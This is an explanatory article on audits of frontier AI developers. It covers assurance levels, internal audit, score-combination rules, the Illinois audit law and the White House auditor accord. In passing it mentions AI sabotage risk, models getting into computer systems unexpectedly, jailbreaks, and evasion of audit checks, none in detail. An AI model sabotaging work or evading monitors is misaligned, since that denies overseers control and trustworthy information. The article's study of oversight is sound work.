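*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for outside audits. Independent experts with access to confidential information would verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against company policy, the law and the industry's best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would leave out broader social changes, such as the gradual loss of skills, and would apply mainly to developers that keep their model weights private.

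Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should judge the company as a whole to avoid an abstraction error, the proposal's term for drawing the wrong conclusion by treating one part as if it represented everything. Auditors might approve the main public model without examining a riskier internal one. The developer might loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation might still help with it when software links many smaller steps together. Or the public service might be well protected while the model's weights are easy to steal.

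The stolen weights and the linked steps are cases of dependence, in which an auditor can infer little about the whole from a good result for one part. An unexamined model or a later change would mislead an auditor even if every practice worked independently.

Under the proposal, auditors would examine models and the systems around them, computing hardware, and governance. Records of a developer's hardware use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, helps auditors decide how far to trust it.

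Because deeper audits cost more, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Differences between documents and actual practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
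| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; decision and incident records; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

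They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

If practices depend on each other, the step from level 1 to level 2 is especially valuable. Level 1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. Level 2 auditors repeat some of the company's evaluations, read its release checklists and escalation logs, and ask staff in several departments how they make decisions in practice. They could confirm, for example, that the company followed its release rule for a particular model. The same evidence is most of what an auditor needs to trace a finding.

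Audits also go out of date at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring filter settings automatically. A certificate would no longer be valid once the conditions behind it changed. For example, an auditor could approve a sound release rule in March, and in April an engineer could switch off the monitoring that the rule relies on.

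The argument for whole-company audits rests on reasoning and on failures in other industries, such as Boeing's excessive self-certification before the 737 MAX crashes, rather than on a comparison of how much harm broad and narrow audits prevent. Several contributors work for organisations that test or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and these organisations could gain business from the plan. For the same money, a specialist who examines only weight security may find more flaws there than a general auditor would. Narrow audits would be better if practices turned out to be mostly independent.

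### Auditors inside the company

Many large companies also have internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report directly to the board rather than to the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how developers could do the same.

Audits can examine models, the systems around them, or governance. Model audits test dangerous abilities and filters. They give the most direct evidence but cost the most and go out of date fastest, as people discover new jailbreaks. System audits cover weight security, monitoring and incident response. Governance audits cover arrangements such as who can stop a release, and their results stay valid longest because these arrangements seldom change.

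A multi-level audit joins all three, so it is well suited to tracing a finding across them. Gomez and colleagues expect it to have the highest total cost, though shared planning and evidence could reduce it. They also call it the most resilient option, because controls at one level can detect or make up for a decline at another. This is true where controls overlap, but good board oversight can't make up for weak security once someone has stolen the weights, so auditors need to know which controls can replace each other.

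Internal auditors can also work closer to the developers' pace. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would have to cover about three releases. They see advantages in a team that combines a permanent chief auditor inside the company with outside specialists who get only the information they need.

The EU code requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It doesn't require an internal audit department. Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors too close to the company to reassure outsiders on their own. Internal auditors could reasonably trace every serious finding, and outside auditors could retrace a random sample.

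### Averages, minimums and best scores

Auditors and rating organisations often combine many results into one score, and each method of doing so assumes something about how the practices depend on each other. Suppose developer A scores 60 on four practices and 0 on the fifth, while developer B scores 48 on all five.

| Scoring rule | Developer A | Developer B | When the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
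| Average | 48 | 48 | Each practice prevents harm independently |
| Minimum | 0 | 48 | Attackers can freely choose the weakest path |
| All-or-none, with a pass mark of 40 | Fail | Pass | Every practice is necessary, and the pass mark is meaningful |
| Best score | 60 | 48 | The practices fully replace each other |

Averaging scores across practices makes sense when each practice prevents harm on its own, as with hand-washing and skin-cleaning in the Michigan hospitals, which block different sources of infection. Practices that prevent more harm should count for more in the average.

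Thomas Nolan and Donald Berwick argued for all-or-none scoring of hospital care in 2006. Under this method, a patient counts as properly treated only if they receive every recommended element. If five elements each reach 90% of patients, and omissions are independent, the average score is 90% but only 59% of patients receive all five. The 59% figure is the right one if missing any element defeats the purpose of the care.

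If safety practices don't depend on each other, all-or-none scoring can hide real progress. Hospital 5 in the surgical checklist study, for example, would have scored zero both before and after its large improvement. The result also depends heavily on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 50 instead of 40, developers A and B both fail.

When practices form a chain, even the minimum score can overstate how well they work together. If B's scores meant that each of five necessary steps worked 48% of the time, independently, all five would work only about 2.5% of the time. A score of 48 rarely means a 48% success rate, though.

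When practices are true substitutes, an audit should count only the highest score among them. If two filters always fail on the same requests, a developer with one gains nothing from adding the other and should lose no marks for leaving it out. The method that Stelling and colleagues used for SaferAI already takes the highest score when there are alternative ways to meet one goal. But that score is too low for filters that fail independently, since two that each stop 60% of attempts would together stop 84%.

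Rating most developers requires a mixture of these rules. Suppose the five practices are evaluation, filters, refusal training, weight security and incident response. A rater could treat filters and refusal training as full substitutes, take the better of their two scores, and then take the lowest of that score and the other three. A would get 60 and beat B if its zero is for refusal training, but would get 0 and lose if the zero is for weight security. The rater therefore has to decide how the practices depend on each other before ranking the developers, and nobody has yet measured that dependence.

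Whether an audit uses the average score or the lowest one also affects real rankings. On the average of SaferAI's four group scores, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%, but on the lowest score OpenAI leads by 28% to 21%. xAI falls from 16% to 5%. This doesn't make the lowest score more accurate, because nobody has shown that the weakest of these four groups determines how well they work together.

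A minimum is also sensitive to scoring errors. Suppose B deserves 48 on every practice, but each score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low. The average will usually be close to 48, while the minimum will be 38 in 31 cases out of 32.

### The audits that are coming

Two sets of audits are planned in the United States. Illinois law requires one set, and six companies have promised the other to the White House.

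| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Legal duty | Voluntary promise |
| Start | 1 January 2028 at the earliest, then yearly | Companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| What auditors check | Compliance with the law's framework requirements | Whether internal controls work |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | No terms reported |
| Who receives the results | State officials, and the public in redacted form | A committee of the company's board |

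Under the Illinois law, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must provide unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must come out within 30 days.

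Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring auditors to check compliance with its section on safety frameworks. Skadden says auditors check compliance with the Act's obligations more generally and assess the developer's internal controls for meeting them. Assessing those controls would bring auditors closer to examining how practices depend on each other.

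An auditor will largely be checking whether a developer keeps promises it wrote itself. Stelling and colleagues concluded that current frameworks are more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account, partly because many commitments leave room for discretion. A developer that says it "may" act on a finding can ignore the finding and still pass. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied". If practices depend on each other, a developer could keep four promises out of five and still lose most of the protection.

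In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to introduce internal controls, hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee consider the reports of internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On paper, this connects the safety controls to an audit, and the audit to board members with authority.

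The companies set dates for these steps in December. By the end of the year they are to form an internal team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That would cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but the reported terms don't mention theft of weights or help with biological weapons.

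Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor could advise on the standards during that month, but would later be judging their own advice. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding".

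### Secrets, independence and scarce experts

To trace a finding, auditors need to see some of a developer's most sensitive material, such as working jailbreaks, security designs and minutes of release decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at the company's offices, or on secure systems where they can run tests without taking data away. OpenMined has tried such a system with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small models that were not in production.

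Another suggestion in the proposal is to divide sensitive information among several auditors. This protects secrets but can bring back the original problem, because there may be no auditor who sees both of two practices that depend on each other. The proposal therefore gives one lead auditor responsibility for the whole audit. The lead auditor would still need to see enough of each part to follow a finding from one to another.

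Independence is hard to secure when developers choose and pay their auditors, because an auditor may go easy on a company to keep its business. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about audit firms that depend on a few large clients. Other fields commonly treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm that earned all its fees equally from the accord's six signatories would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing may need a higher limit, and call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

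Qualified people are also scarce, and many of them own shares in AI developers. The proposal would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other specialists help if they disclose their holdings. With so few experts, auditors might do better to trace several findings through the clearest links between practices, such as from monitoring to incident response, than to examine every practice briefly.

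Harsh scoring can also give developers a reason to hide their weaknesses. Suppose a developer scores 60 on four practices and 10 on the fifth, and can keep the fifth out of its rating by disclosing nothing about it. Hiding the weakness raises the rating by 10 points, from 50 to 60, if the rating is the average score, but by 50 points, from 10 to 60, if it is the lowest score.

Giving undisclosed practices a zero would remove the reward for hiding a weakness, since the developer's minimum would be 0 if it hid the weakness and 10 if it disclosed it. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without good reason. They also expect developers to have a chance to fix problems before auditors publish, so disclosing a weakness would do them less harm. A developer may have good reason to keep its security measures from the public, but an auditor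 could inspect them privately and publish only the score.
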